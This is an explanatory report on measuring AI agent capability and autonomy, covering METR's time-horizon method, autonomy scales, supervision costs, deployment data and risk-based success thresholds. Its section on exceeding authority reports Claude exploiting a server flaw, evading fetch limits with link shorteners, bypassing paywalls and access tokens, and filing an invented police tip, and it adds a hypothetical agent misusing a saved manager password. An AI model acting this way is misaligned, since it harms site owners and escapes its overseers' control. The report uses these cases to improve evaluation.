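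METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models, had a 50% horizon of just under an hour, compared with about two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019. The horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. The 80% horizons were about a fifth as long and followed a similar trend.

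In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* replaced the original suite of 170 tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, generally because a description was confusing, an agent could easily exploit the grader, or the grader made mistakes. The new suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had measured human times for only 5 of them.

| Model | 50% horizon, old suite | 50% horizon, new suite | 95% interval, new suite |
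|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 |

The models were the same in both columns. GPT-5's time horizon rose 55% mainly because METR changed the tasks, though chance and a move to different testing software also played a part. Older models' horizons fell and newer ones' rose, which shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. The new suite provides some confirmation of the exponential trend, but less than an entirely new set of tasks would, because it shares 155 tasks with the old suite, as Zhao points out.

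This suite, too, soon had too few hard tasks to measure the best models precisely. In February 2026, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, attributes the wide interval to the shortage of hard tasks. To find the length at which an agent's success rate falls to half, an evaluator needs plenty of tasks that the agent usually fails. The suite had only 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 completed 14 of them at least once and 4 reliably. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she expected over 100 hours.

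On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks.

### The update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presents new evidence on how well public models do the kinds of work that could speed up AI research. The full title includes the claim that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

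The update includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), relaying a report in The Information, says that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, horizons grow about tenfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold at the original paper's seven-month doubling time.

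METR also added open-ended tasks that require judgement, and models did worse on these. In one task, models scored philosophical arguments less well than humans did. In another, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers then judged. Reports differ on whether any of the designs were useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful. It would help to know how often the same staff approve designs by human researchers, since good new evaluations are hard for anyone to produce.

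Models may be weaker at these tasks because of how developers train them. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and is harder to apply when success is vague or takes months to confirm. The tasks in METR's original suites all had automatic graders, so those horizons were measured on the kind of work for which training has been most effective. Sayash Kapoor, one of the researchers who developed the twelve reliability metrics, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work.

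### How much depends on the curve and the tasks

In March 2026, METR examined how much its estimates depended on its choices of method. It had just corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, which had penalised steep slopes. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

Another weakness of the logistic curve is that better results can lower the 50% horizon. When METR changed every Opus 4.6 run on a task shorter than 15 minutes to a success, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours.

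This happens because the logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. Agents occasionally fail them, and the curve can fit those failures only by becoming shallower. A shallower curve drops below 80% sooner but reaches 50% later. With no tasks over 30 hours, there was little data on long tasks to make the curve steeper, so part of the 12 hours came from Opus 4.6's mistakes on easy tasks.

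METR tried about ten other ways of fitting the data. Reasonable alternatives changed Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of 2. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model best predicted results on task families left out of the fit. METR instead estimates a separate slope for each model, which apparently added more noise than information.

The choice of tasks mattered more. About 15% of the suite is public, and removing those tasks cut Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. For most other models, the change was within 5–10%. Nearly all the drop for Opus 4.6 came from RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning research tasks in which the agent has to optimise something. On four of the five, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0–50% of its runs and Opus 4.6 in 86–100%.

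The evidence suggests that contamination did not cause this jump. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorised solutions. Opus 4.6 also does unusually well on other optimisation tasks, so it probably was better at this kind of work. If so, the 7-hour estimate is no more correct than the 12-hour one, and the difference between them shows how much a handful of tasks can contribute to a horizon.

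*How to game the METR plot* made a similar complaint about the old suite, which had only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most for the leading models at the time. It argued that one or two extra successes in that range would raise a model's horizon significantly, and that a developer could get them by training on machine-learning and cybersecurity problems.

### Errors in the human times

METR's curve treats each task's length as exact, though people's times vary a lot. METR compared repeated attempts at the same tasks and found that 80% of individual times were within a factor of about 3 of the task's estimated true length. Where it had both an expert's guess and measured times, 80% of the guesses were within a factor of 4 of the measured times.

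Random errors of this size don't cancel out. Suppose ten tasks each take 8 hours, but their recorded lengths range from 3 to 20 hours. Those recorded at 20 hours will be among the longest in the suite, and an agent that completes them will get credit for 20-hour tasks. The tasks with the longest recorded times are likely to include many overestimates, which raises the 50% horizons of the best models.

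To estimate the effect, METR added more random error to the task lengths, measured how the horizon changed, and projected the trend back to zero error. This gave Opus 4.6 a horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes. METR considers the result very uncertain and can't rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%. The table compares the estimates for Opus 4.6.

| Analysis | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard | 11 hours 59 minutes |
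| All runs on tasks under 15 minutes changed to successes | about 9 hours |
| Adjusted for errors in human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in human times | 5 hours 20 minutes |

All of these lie within the published interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, though the last one barely does. Most of the alternatives METR tried lowered the 50% horizon, so a single figure for Opus 4.6 should probably be below 12 hours.

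Leaving out people's failed attempts has the opposite effect. Suppose two people finish a task in 2 and 3 hours, and a third gives up after 8. METR's method puts the task's length at about 2.4 hours, although the third attempt suggests that a typical professional would need longer. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, included the failed attempts and found that horizons rose by 28–47%. He also found that horizons would rise or fall by a factor of 2.3 if the human times were systematically off by as much as one person's time usually differs from another's.

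The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of his analysis. An error that multiplies every task length by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time. If a horizon grows from 1 hour to 16 hours in 16 months, it has doubled four times, once every 4 months. If every task really takes 2.3 times as long as METR thought, the horizon grew from 2.3 hours to about 37, which is still four doublings.

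Errors that grow with task length would change the estimated doubling time. ErnestScribbler raises one possibility he couldn't test, that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people. The recorded times for those tasks would then be too short compared with the times for easy tasks. In the example, if only the long tasks' times should be 2.3 times longer, the horizon grew from 1 hour to 37 and doubled about every 3.1 months, so progress would have been faster than METR reported.

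### Whether human time measures difficulty

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on 228 tasks and 26 models, with a method from educational testing called *item-response theory*. It gives each task a difficulty and each model an ability, and estimates both from the record of which models succeeded at which tasks. They replaced the logarithm of task length in METR's formula with a flexible function f that is the same for every model:

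log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × f(log t)

Here α is the model's ability. If METR's assumption were right, f would be a straight line. It was close to a straight line for most task lengths, but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where tasks that took people longer were hardly any harder for AI.

Advancing from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than advancing from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Understanding AI describes GPT-5's tasks as 5,400 times "harder" than GPT-2's, because 3 hours is 5,400 times 2 seconds. That figure compares how long the tasks take humans, and Nguyen and Fithian's results are a good reason not to treat it as a ratio of difficulty.

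Their curves predicted results on unseen task families better than the logistic baseline on all 12 measures they used. Much of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of these models' new estimates fell outside METR's original 95% intervals. These models are old, so the correction changes the earlier part of the trend more than the latest figures. On METR's chart, a model with a 15-minute horizon is almost two doublings ahead of one with a 4-minute horizon, but their success rates differ only slightly at every task length.

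Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the models' abilities without converting them to human time. After rescaling, the abilities were almost identical to METR's published horizons. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of which models are better at these tasks and by how much, even where the minutes are wrong.

Tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty. If length alone determined the success rate and every run were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs should have ended in all successes or all failures, but 83% did. In some other kinds of work, the time a human needs is an even weaker predictor of AI success. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding of little correlation between the two in video understanding, and another group's similar finding for a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

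*The “Length” of “Horizons”* questions whether hours are a sensible measure of difficulty for very different tasks. Factoring an enormous number is hard because of the computation it needs, while persuading a hostile head of state to end a war is hard for other reasons. This is a strong objection to using a single horizon for all work, but a weaker one to a horizon for software tasks, where Nguyen and Fithian found that the time a task takes humans predicts its difficulty well overall.

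A horizon also depends on the tasks and people used to measure it. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to mathematical programming puzzles. The half-life formula ranked the models in nearly the same order and gave horizons of a similar size. But the paper warns against treating the horizons as fixed properties of the models, since they depend on which human times are used, the type of task and the attempts available for each model.

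### Tasks that take weeks or months

Very long tasks may be collections of shorter ones. Cotra observes that several people couldn't usefully split the debugging of one failing test, because each action depends on everything learned so far. A team can divide a month of software work, with one person building the checkout page while another builds the inventory panel, and will often finish sooner. She compares this to a maths test with 100 elementary questions, which is really 100 thirty-second tasks. Many large software projects may likewise be collections of tasks that each take a few weeks.

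If that were entirely true, an agent that could reliably complete 80-hour tasks could keep making progress on a project of any size. One agent would plan and divide the work, others would do the parts, and all would keep written records. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work. People on large projects benefit from understanding the whole in ways they never write down, and dividing a six-month project into parts that workers without that understanding could complete might take two months. But agents are cheaper and more patient than people, so they can do far more planning and documentation than a human team would tolerate.

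One proposal is to measure large tasks by how long a whole team would take. A project that takes one person a year but a team of twelve five weeks would count as five weeks. This would stop an agent's time horizon from growing just because a project has many separable parts. But timing teams would be much more expensive than timing individuals, and METR already lacks human times for most of its tasks over eight hours.

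Nguyen and Fithian also warn that the relation between human time and AI difficulty could have a second flat stretch, or a steep one, at task lengths that nobody has tested yet. An agent's horizon might then rise quickly from one week to one month without the agent becoming much better, or barely change while the agent improved. They recommend publishing a plot of difficulty against human time alongside the horizons whenever a suite grows to include longer tasks.

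### Horizons and everyday work

METR's original paper found that agents did much worse on "messier", less structured tasks, and the maintainers' code reviews showed that much work can pass automatic tests and still need revision. More recent comparisons with real jobs have had similar results. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch AI's general index of AI capabilities, met its standard for an employee.

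*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons with data from inside two AI companies. Naam used estimates of what METR's 80% horizons would be for recent models, extrapolated from the models' scores on Epoch AI's index. The estimated horizons were 33 times as long as the 80% horizon OpenAI reported for its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's.

Part of this gap may come from a difference in units. If the companies' figures measure hours worked by staff who know the code, and a newcomer would need five times as long, the 33-fold gap shrinks to less than sevenfold. The extrapolation is also weak, because the 80% horizon is so sensitive to the slope of the curve. But Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's trend would predict, and a constant difference in units can't explain slower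 growth. Staff may have given the agents harder work as the agents improved, or progress on tasks with automatic graders may carry over only partly to the rest of the job.

An in-house figure would be more useful to the airline. The airline could time its own programmers on a random sample of last year's changes to the booking software, run the agent on the same changes, and have the programmers judge the agent's work as they would a colleague's. The resulting horizon would probably be shorter than METR's, and it would be measured in working hours that the airline pays for.

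## Measuring how much an agent does without human help

An agent with a time horizon of a week may still stop every minute if an airline using it requires a programmer to approve each command. If the airline removes that requirement, the agent becomes more autonomous, though its model is no more skilful. A measure of autonomy must therefore account for permissions and supervision as well as skill.

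Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes autonomy as the joint result of the model, the user and the product. The model may stop to ask a question, the user may interrupt it, and the product may require approval before an action. Testing the model alone can't show how the three will combine at the airline.

### Levels based on the user's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to work without the user's involvement. Its scale has five levels, each named after the user's role. In the table, the user is a clerk who gives the agent a ticket to change.

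| Level | User's role | How the work proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The clerk plans and makes the change, and asks the agent to look up a fare rule |
| 2 | Collaborator | They share the steps, and the clerk can take over the agent's part at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work but asks for the clerk's advice and preferences along the way |
| 4 | Approver | The agent contacts the clerk only when it is stuck or needs approval for something important, such as charging a fee |
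| 5 | Observer | The clerk can read the log and switch the agent off, but has no other control |

Such scales are much older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts these five levels, traces them to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for controlling undersea equipment remotely. The level names differ between scales. In a scale by Morris and colleagues, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises, the AI is the consultant at Level 2 and the collaborator at Level 3. An evaluator who reports a level should say which scale it comes from.

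Feng and colleagues deliberately leave an agent's tools out of their scale, so the level doesn't measure how much harm an agent can do. An agent that can only use a calculator may do little harm even if it runs all day without supervision. An airline's agent that asks before issuing each refund is at a lower level, but it may still lose the airline a lot of money if a clerk approves the requests without reading them. The level also doesn't measure how often an agent needs someone. One Level 4 agent might ask for approval once a month and another fifty times a day.

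On this scale, an agent has only one user, whom Feng and colleagues define as the one who makes the initial request. If a customer writes to the agent directly, the customer is the user, and the scale has no role for the clerk who supervises the conversation. The user can also be another AI system, so even a Level 3 agent may work without human involvement.

Feng and colleagues propose finding an agent's level through an *assisted evaluation*. The evaluator sets a success threshold and runs the agent without help. If the agent falls short, she runs it again with someone who can approve or reject its actions, then with someone who can also give advice, and so on until it reaches the threshold. The level depends on how much help the agent needed.

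This procedure measures how much help an agent needs, which can differ from how independently it behaves. An agent that books the wrong flight would get a low level even if it consulted no one. The procedure is more useful for assessing risk. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that fails to earn money on its own but succeeds once a user clicks "approve" is about as risky as one that needs no click. A test that allowed no help would miss that risk.

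*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes scoring the code of an agent's scaffold without running the agent, which is cheaper. The code can show whether the agent has to ask before issuing a refund, but not how often it will ask in practice or whether the clerk will read the request.

### What to record

If the record of hints, approvals and restarts also shows who initiated each one and how long it took, the evaluator can calculate several measures from it:

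- *Unaided completion* is the share of tasks the agent finishes correctly without any intervention.
- *Interventions per task* is the average number of times a person steps in.
- *Time between interventions* is the agent's total working time divided by the number of interventions.
- *Help-seeking* has two parts: how often the agent asks when it needs help, and how many of its requests for help are necessary.
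- *Staying within authority* is the share of runs in which the agent does only what it has permission to do.

The evaluator has to decide beforehand what counts as an intervention. A clerk who approves seven steps without changing anything has spent time on the task but hasn't corrected the agent. The evaluator should therefore count approvals and corrections separately.

### One agent under three kinds of supervision

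Suppose the airline gives an agent the same 100 difficult requests under three conditions. In the first, the agent works without help. In the second, it can ask a clerk for one hint per request. In the third, a clerk approves or rejects each of seven steps.

| Supervision | Requests completed | Clerk's involvement | Time spent supervising |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 62 | None | 0 minutes |
| One hint if the agent asks | 74 | 30 hints | 60 minutes |
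| Approval at each step | 90 | 700 decisions, including 40 rejections | 350 minutes |

The 90% is the success rate of the agent and the clerk together. If a tired clerk approved everything, that rate would probably fall to about 62%.

With hints available, the agent completed 58 requests without asking and 16 after asking. The unaided runs show whether it asked at the right times. On its own, it had failed 26 of the 30 requests on which it later asked for a hint, and 12 of the other 70. It therefore asked in 26 of the 38 cases where it needed help (68%), and 26 of its 30 questions were necessary (87%). The 12 failures without a question are the most worrying for the airline, because the clerk had no warning. Since results vary between runs, the airline should run each request several times without help before deciding whether the agent needed any.

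Time between interventions can be misleading because it depends on how fast the agent works. If the agent works for 4 minutes on each request, it averages 13 minutes between hints. A version that worked twice as fast and asked for the same 30 hints would average less than 7 minutes, so it would look less autonomous even though the clerk had no more to do. If there are no interventions, the total working time is only a lower limit on the time between them.

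The best kind of supervision depends on how long a failure takes to repair. The clerk would need 12 minutes per request, or 1,200 minutes in total, to do all the work herself. The next table adds the time she spends repairing failures to her supervision time, assuming she notices every failure.

| Supervision | Total if a failure takes 12 minutes to repair | Total if it takes 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
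| No help | 456 minutes | 1,140 minutes |
| One hint if the agent asks | 372 minutes | 840 minutes |
| Approval at each step | 470 minutes | 650 minutes |

Approving every step is the slowest option when failures are easy to repair and the fastest when they are hard to repair. It becomes faster than giving hints when a repair takes more than about 18 minutes. If repairs take half an hour, the unsupervised agent saves the clerk almost no time.

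### When the customer also has to act

Involving a person can also make a task harder. To rebook a passenger on an international flight, the airline's agent may have to talk her through uploading a passport photo from her phone. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of such cooperation in a simulated phone company. Only the agent could change anything in the original τ-bench, but in τ²-bench a model playing the customer can also act, using 30 tools that check or change the settings of a simulated phone.

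A customer might report that her mobile data doesn't work. The agent can turn on roaming in the company's records, but only the customer can turn off airplane mode. At the end, a program checks whether the phone works. The researchers combined small faults of this kind into 2,285 tasks, chose 114 and ran each four times.

In another test mode, the agent worked without a customer. It received a written summary of the problem and controlled the phone itself. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 completed 34% of tasks when it had to guide the customer, 18 percentage points less than when it worked alone. OpenAI's o4-mini completed 42% with a customer, 25 points less than alone.

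Barres and colleagues attribute the drop to communication and coordination. Some of it may have other causes, since the agent working alone also received the criteria for success. In 3 of 50 conversations that people reviewed, the simulated customer made a mistake that prevented the agent from completing the task. These effects seem too small to explain the whole drop. In another test, the researchers gave the agent the correct sequence of actions for both sides, so it only had to get the customer to follow it. This helped o4-mini more than GPT-4.1.

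Success also depended on the customer. Agents generally did better with a patient office administrator than with an anxious retired librarian who found technical terms confusing. When the researchers gave the simulated customer no personality, agents did about as badly as with the librarian, or worse. An airline that tests its agent only with calm, competent customers will overestimate how well it handles other customers.

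Newer models complete nearly all of these phone tasks. OpenAI reported scores of 96.7% for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 98.7% for GPT-5.2 that December. The airline therefore can't use the 2025 gaps to judge current models, but it can still compare the two modes on harder tasks of its own.

### Independence in deployed products

Tests can't show how much freedom people will give an agent in practice. Anthropic measured this in Claude Code, its programming agent, by timing each *turn* from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. In October 2025, one turn in a thousand lasted more than about 25 minutes, and by January 2026 one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. The increase was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic concludes that better models were not the only cause.

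Two other measures, approvals and interruptions, seem to conflict. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with about 750. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop checking every action in advance and instead watch the work and step in when something goes wrong. An evaluator who counted only interruptions would conclude that experienced users give the agent less autonomy, even though they let it act without approvals more often.

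Selection could explain part of this pattern. People who distrusted the agent may have given up long before their 750th session, and those who remained may have chosen tasks that suited it. In a later Anthropic analysis of about 400,000 sessions, users spent an average of 20 hours a week with Claude Code, so they are hardly typical of people trying an agent for the first time. Claude Code also requires approval by default, and some users may have taken a while to find the setting that turns this off.

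Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. This is only weak evidence that it asks for help well, because Anthropic doesn't know whether it asked at the right moments. Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. This suggests that the staff weren't merely neglecting to correct the agent, although a Claude model judged which sessions succeeded.

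Anthropic also examined almost a million individual actions by agents that its customers had built. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. This figure is probably too high, because the classifier sometimes detected a person where there was none. Because the sample counts actions, agents that take many small steps also count for more. A programming agent that takes 700 actions would count 100 times as much as an airline agent that changes a ticket in 7.

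### Human involvement in Google's code

Companies can also measure how much of their own work still needs people. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI developers track this, because capability tests may not reflect how much work AI has taken over. In October 2026, Google DeepMind published figures showing that AI wrote most of the company's production code but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also finds that parts of AI research are becoming automated while people remain involved.

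Agents' share of the work could be higher or lower than 12%. A programmer counts as contributing whether they correct one line or rewrite everything, so agents may have done most of the work on many of the 88%. The 12% may also be unusually easy changes. If each would take a person 10 minutes and each of the others 2 hours, they would make up only about 1% of the work.

The figure also depends on both the agents' skill and Google's policy. If Google let agents make more changes without consulting anyone, the 88% would fall even if the models stayed the same. To separate the two, Google could let agents finish a random sample of changes alone and have programmers judge the results before anyone used them.

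### The time people save

Less human involvement is useful only if it saves people time, and users can misjudge whether it does. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR had 16 developers list 246 tasks in projects they knew well, then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The developers took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had reduced it by 20%.

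Random assignment prevents developers from using AI only on the tasks that suit it. But the result measures how the developer and the AI perform together, including the time developers spent writing prompts, waiting and checking the output. An agent could write nearly all the code for a task and still slow a developer down if its work took long enough to check.

METR began a new round in August 2025, with newer tools, and published the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Developers from the original study now took an estimated 18% less time with AI than without it (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took an estimated 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both ranges include the possibility of no effect.

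Selection had become a serious problem by then. Between 30% and 50% of the developers reported holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and others declined to take part at all. The missing tasks were probably those on which AI saves the most time. METR therefore thinks the true saving was larger than its estimates, and it is changing the experiment.

### Completing a task by exceeding authority

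An agent that never asks for help may be competent, or it may be doing things it should have asked about. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds of cases. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. It got around restrictions to reach data that required an access token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to evade limits on its tool for fetching web pages.

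Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that one submission was an invented tip to the police. Some other cases also involved government websites. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact". Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company nevertheless cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

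A grader that checked only whether Claude had obtained the data would have passed some of these runs. To avoid this, the evaluator should decide before testing what the agent is allowed to do, write it down, and score each run on both the result and how the agent got it. If the agent reached the right result by exceeding its authority, the run fails and also counts in the violation and severity scores.

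Suppose the airline tests an agent on 100 requests. Twenty of them require waiving a fee, which only a manager may do, but the manager's password is saved in the browser. The agent completes 70 of the 80 ordinary requests. It refers 12 of the other 20 to the manager and uses the password to waive the fee in the remaining 8.

| Way of scoring | Result |
|---|---|
| Reservation is correct | 78 of 100 |
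| Reservation is correct and the agent stayed within its authority | 70 of 100 |
| Agent did the right thing, including referring a request to the manager | 82 of 100 |
| Agent exceeded its authority when it needed a manager | 8 of 20 |

A more careful agent that completed the same 70 requests and referred all 20 others would score 70 on the first measure, 8 points below the agent that misused the password. On the third measure it would score 90, 8 points above that agent.

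The airline should report the 8 of 20 as well as the overall violation rate of 8%. If only 2 of the 100 requests had needed a manager, the same tendency would have produced about one violation, and the agent would have looked much safer. Anthropic's report describes cases but omits the number of times Claude met a restriction and stopped, so readers can't tell from it how often Claude exceeds its authority.

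It isn't always clear what an agent is allowed to do. A limit on a web tool may be a deliberate rule or just a technical shortcoming, and an agent that finds another route to a public page may reasonably have assumed the limit was only technical. Exploiting a flaw to run commands on someone else's server is much harder to excuse. If the airline's instructions don't mention the manager's password, the airline should still count the 8 runs as failures, then state the rule explicitly and test again. An agent that keeps using the password after that shouldn't work without approval, even if every reservation it makes is correct.

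## Setting the required success rate by risk and reporting the result

The airline's corrected success rate was 77.9%. Whether that is high enough depends on how much a correct change is worth, how much harm a mistake does and whether anyone catches the mistake before it reaches the customer.

### Break-even success rates

Suppose a correct change is worth €20 to the airline and a mistake that nobody notices costs it €100. An agent with success rate p then gains 20p − 100(1 − p) euros per request on average. This is positive when

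p > 100 / (100 + 20) = 83.3%

If a mistake costs €10,000, the agent needs a success rate above 10,000/10,020, or 99.8%. At a 77.9% success rate, the airline would lose about €6.50 per request even with the cheaper mistakes.

Checking the work lowers the required success rate. If a clerk's check costs €3 and catches every mistake, and the airline discards the failed work, the average gain per request is 20p − 3 euros. This is positive when p is above 3/20, or 15%, however expensive a mistake would have been. At a success rate of 77.9%, the airline would gain about €12.60 per request.

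Checking an agent's work may still be worthwhile when its success rate is above the break-even rate for unchecked use. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time gains €8 per request unchecked and €15 checked. When each mistake costs €100, checking saves more than it costs until the success rate reaches 97%, where mistakes cost an average of €3 per request, the same as a check.

Clerks miss things too. The table gives the break-even rates if a €3 check catches only nine mistakes in ten.

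| Cost of an unnoticed mistake | No check | Check catches 90% of mistakes | Check catches every mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| €100 | 83.3% | 43.3% | 15% |
| €10,000 | 99.8% | 98.3% | 15% |

All these figures assume that running the agent costs nothing, that every mistake costs the same, and that the request would otherwise go unanswered. In practice, a clerk would answer it. If the clerk's work costs €12 per request, the airline gains €8 per request without the agent, and an unchecked agent has to succeed more than 90% of the time to beat that. With a perfect check, and a clerk who redoes the failed work, the airline spends €3 on every request and saves €12 on every success, so the agent saves money overall if it succeeds more than 25% of the time.

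Mistakes rarely all cost the same. If 98% of them cost €50 and the other 2% cost €10,000, the average is €249 and the break-even success rate for unchecked use is 93%. But an evaluator who found 40 mistakes in a test would have a 45% chance of seeing none of the expensive ones. If she saw none, she might take the average to be €50 and set the required success rate at 71%.

The success rate is also uncertain. The airline's interval of 72% to 84% barely includes 83.3%, so unchecked use would probably lose money. The airline would need about 1,500 runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that an agent succeeds more than 99.8% of the time.

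### When the average is the wrong guide

Averages are a good basis for decisions when gains from later requests can make up for a loss. Suppose each request carries a one-in-a-million chance that the agent wipes out the airline's reservation records, which would cost €10 million. That risk costs an average of €10 per request, so an agent that gains €20 on every other request makes money on average. But at 120,000 requests a year, the airline has an 11% chance of losing its records within the year. If the loss would bankrupt the airline, there would be no later requests to make up for it.

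The airline should instead limit the probability of such a loss. If it accepts a one-in-a-thousand chance per year, the chance per request has to be below one in 120 million. Showing this by testing alone would take about 360 million runs without the failure. The airline therefore needs other evidence, such as proof that the agent has no permission to delete records and that there are backups that the agent can't reach.

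Averages are also a poor guide when the people who bear the loss don't share in the gain. Passengers whose passport details leak get nothing from the €20 that the airline earns on each change. Mistakes can also come all at once. An agent that misreads a new fare rule may overcharge thousands of customers before anyone notices. The average cost per request may be no higher than if the mistakes were scattered, but the airline will have to deal with them together.

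### Work that must succeed every time, and attacks that need to succeed once

After a cancelled flight, an agent may have to make the same change for 20 passengers. If it succeeds 95% of the time and the runs are independent, the probability that it gets all 20 right is 0.95^20, or 36%. If a criminal has a model that breaks into a protected system in 5% of attempts, the probability of at least one success in 20 independent attempts is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. In 100 attempts, it is over 99%.

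The evaluator should use pass^k for the airline's agent and test it under the conditions in which it will work, because each passenger gets one attempt and a failure leaves someone without a seat. She should use pass@k to assess what the criminal could do, because he can discard 19 failures and use the one attempt that worked. He will also look for the setup that works best, so the evaluator needs strong elicitation and should set k to the number of attempts a determined attacker could make.

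The right k depends on the attack. An attacker can tell immediately whether a program opens a locked system, and so knows which attempt to keep. Advice on growing a virus may take weeks in a laboratory to check. A failed attempt can also alert the defenders, which leaves the attacker with fewer tries. If an attack takes 40 steps and a mistake at any of them would expose it, the attacker needs reliability too. The evaluator should then treat the whole attack as one task and calculate pass@k for it.

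The 64% assumes that every attempt has the same 5% chance. If the model always breaks into 5% of systems and never into the rest, 20 attempts at one system still have only a 5% chance of getting in. But an attacker who doesn't care which system he enters again has about a 64% chance if he tries 20 different ones.

A short test with no successes provides little reassurance. If all 20 of an evaluator's runs fail, she can be 95% confident only that the success rate is below 14%. At a 14% success rate, an attacker who tries 20 times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To show with the same confidence that this chance is below 5%, she needs 1,169 failures in a row, and the result applies only to the elicitation she used.

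### Tests that rule a danger out

Few evaluators can attempt a real attack a thousand times, and with biological weapons they can't attempt one at all, so they use easier substitutes. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask developers to state which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability, and whether they chose those scores before testing.

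Their worked example is a multiple-choice test on solving problems in laboratory experiments, on which science undergraduates score 60%. Answering such questions is probably much easier than helping someone in a real laboratory, so a model that scores below 60% is very unlikely to give expert help, and the developer can rule this ability out. A score of 60% or more is only weak evidence of the ability, because a model may do well on multiple-choice questions and still give poor advice during an experiment. The developer then has to run harder tests.

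Scores also vary by chance. On a 100-question test, a score of 55% has a 95% interval of about 45% to 64%, so an evaluator can't be confident that the underlying score is below 60%. A score of 50% would be low enough, because its interval is 40% to just under 60%.

As models improve, they pass the easy tests, and developers lose their simplest argument for safety, which is that a model fails those tests. Harder tests are slower and more expensive. One kind, the *uplift study*, measures how much better people do at a task with AI than with existing tools such as web search. In November 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft guide to such studies, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, where SI stands for superintelligence. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027.

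### How companies turn results into decisions
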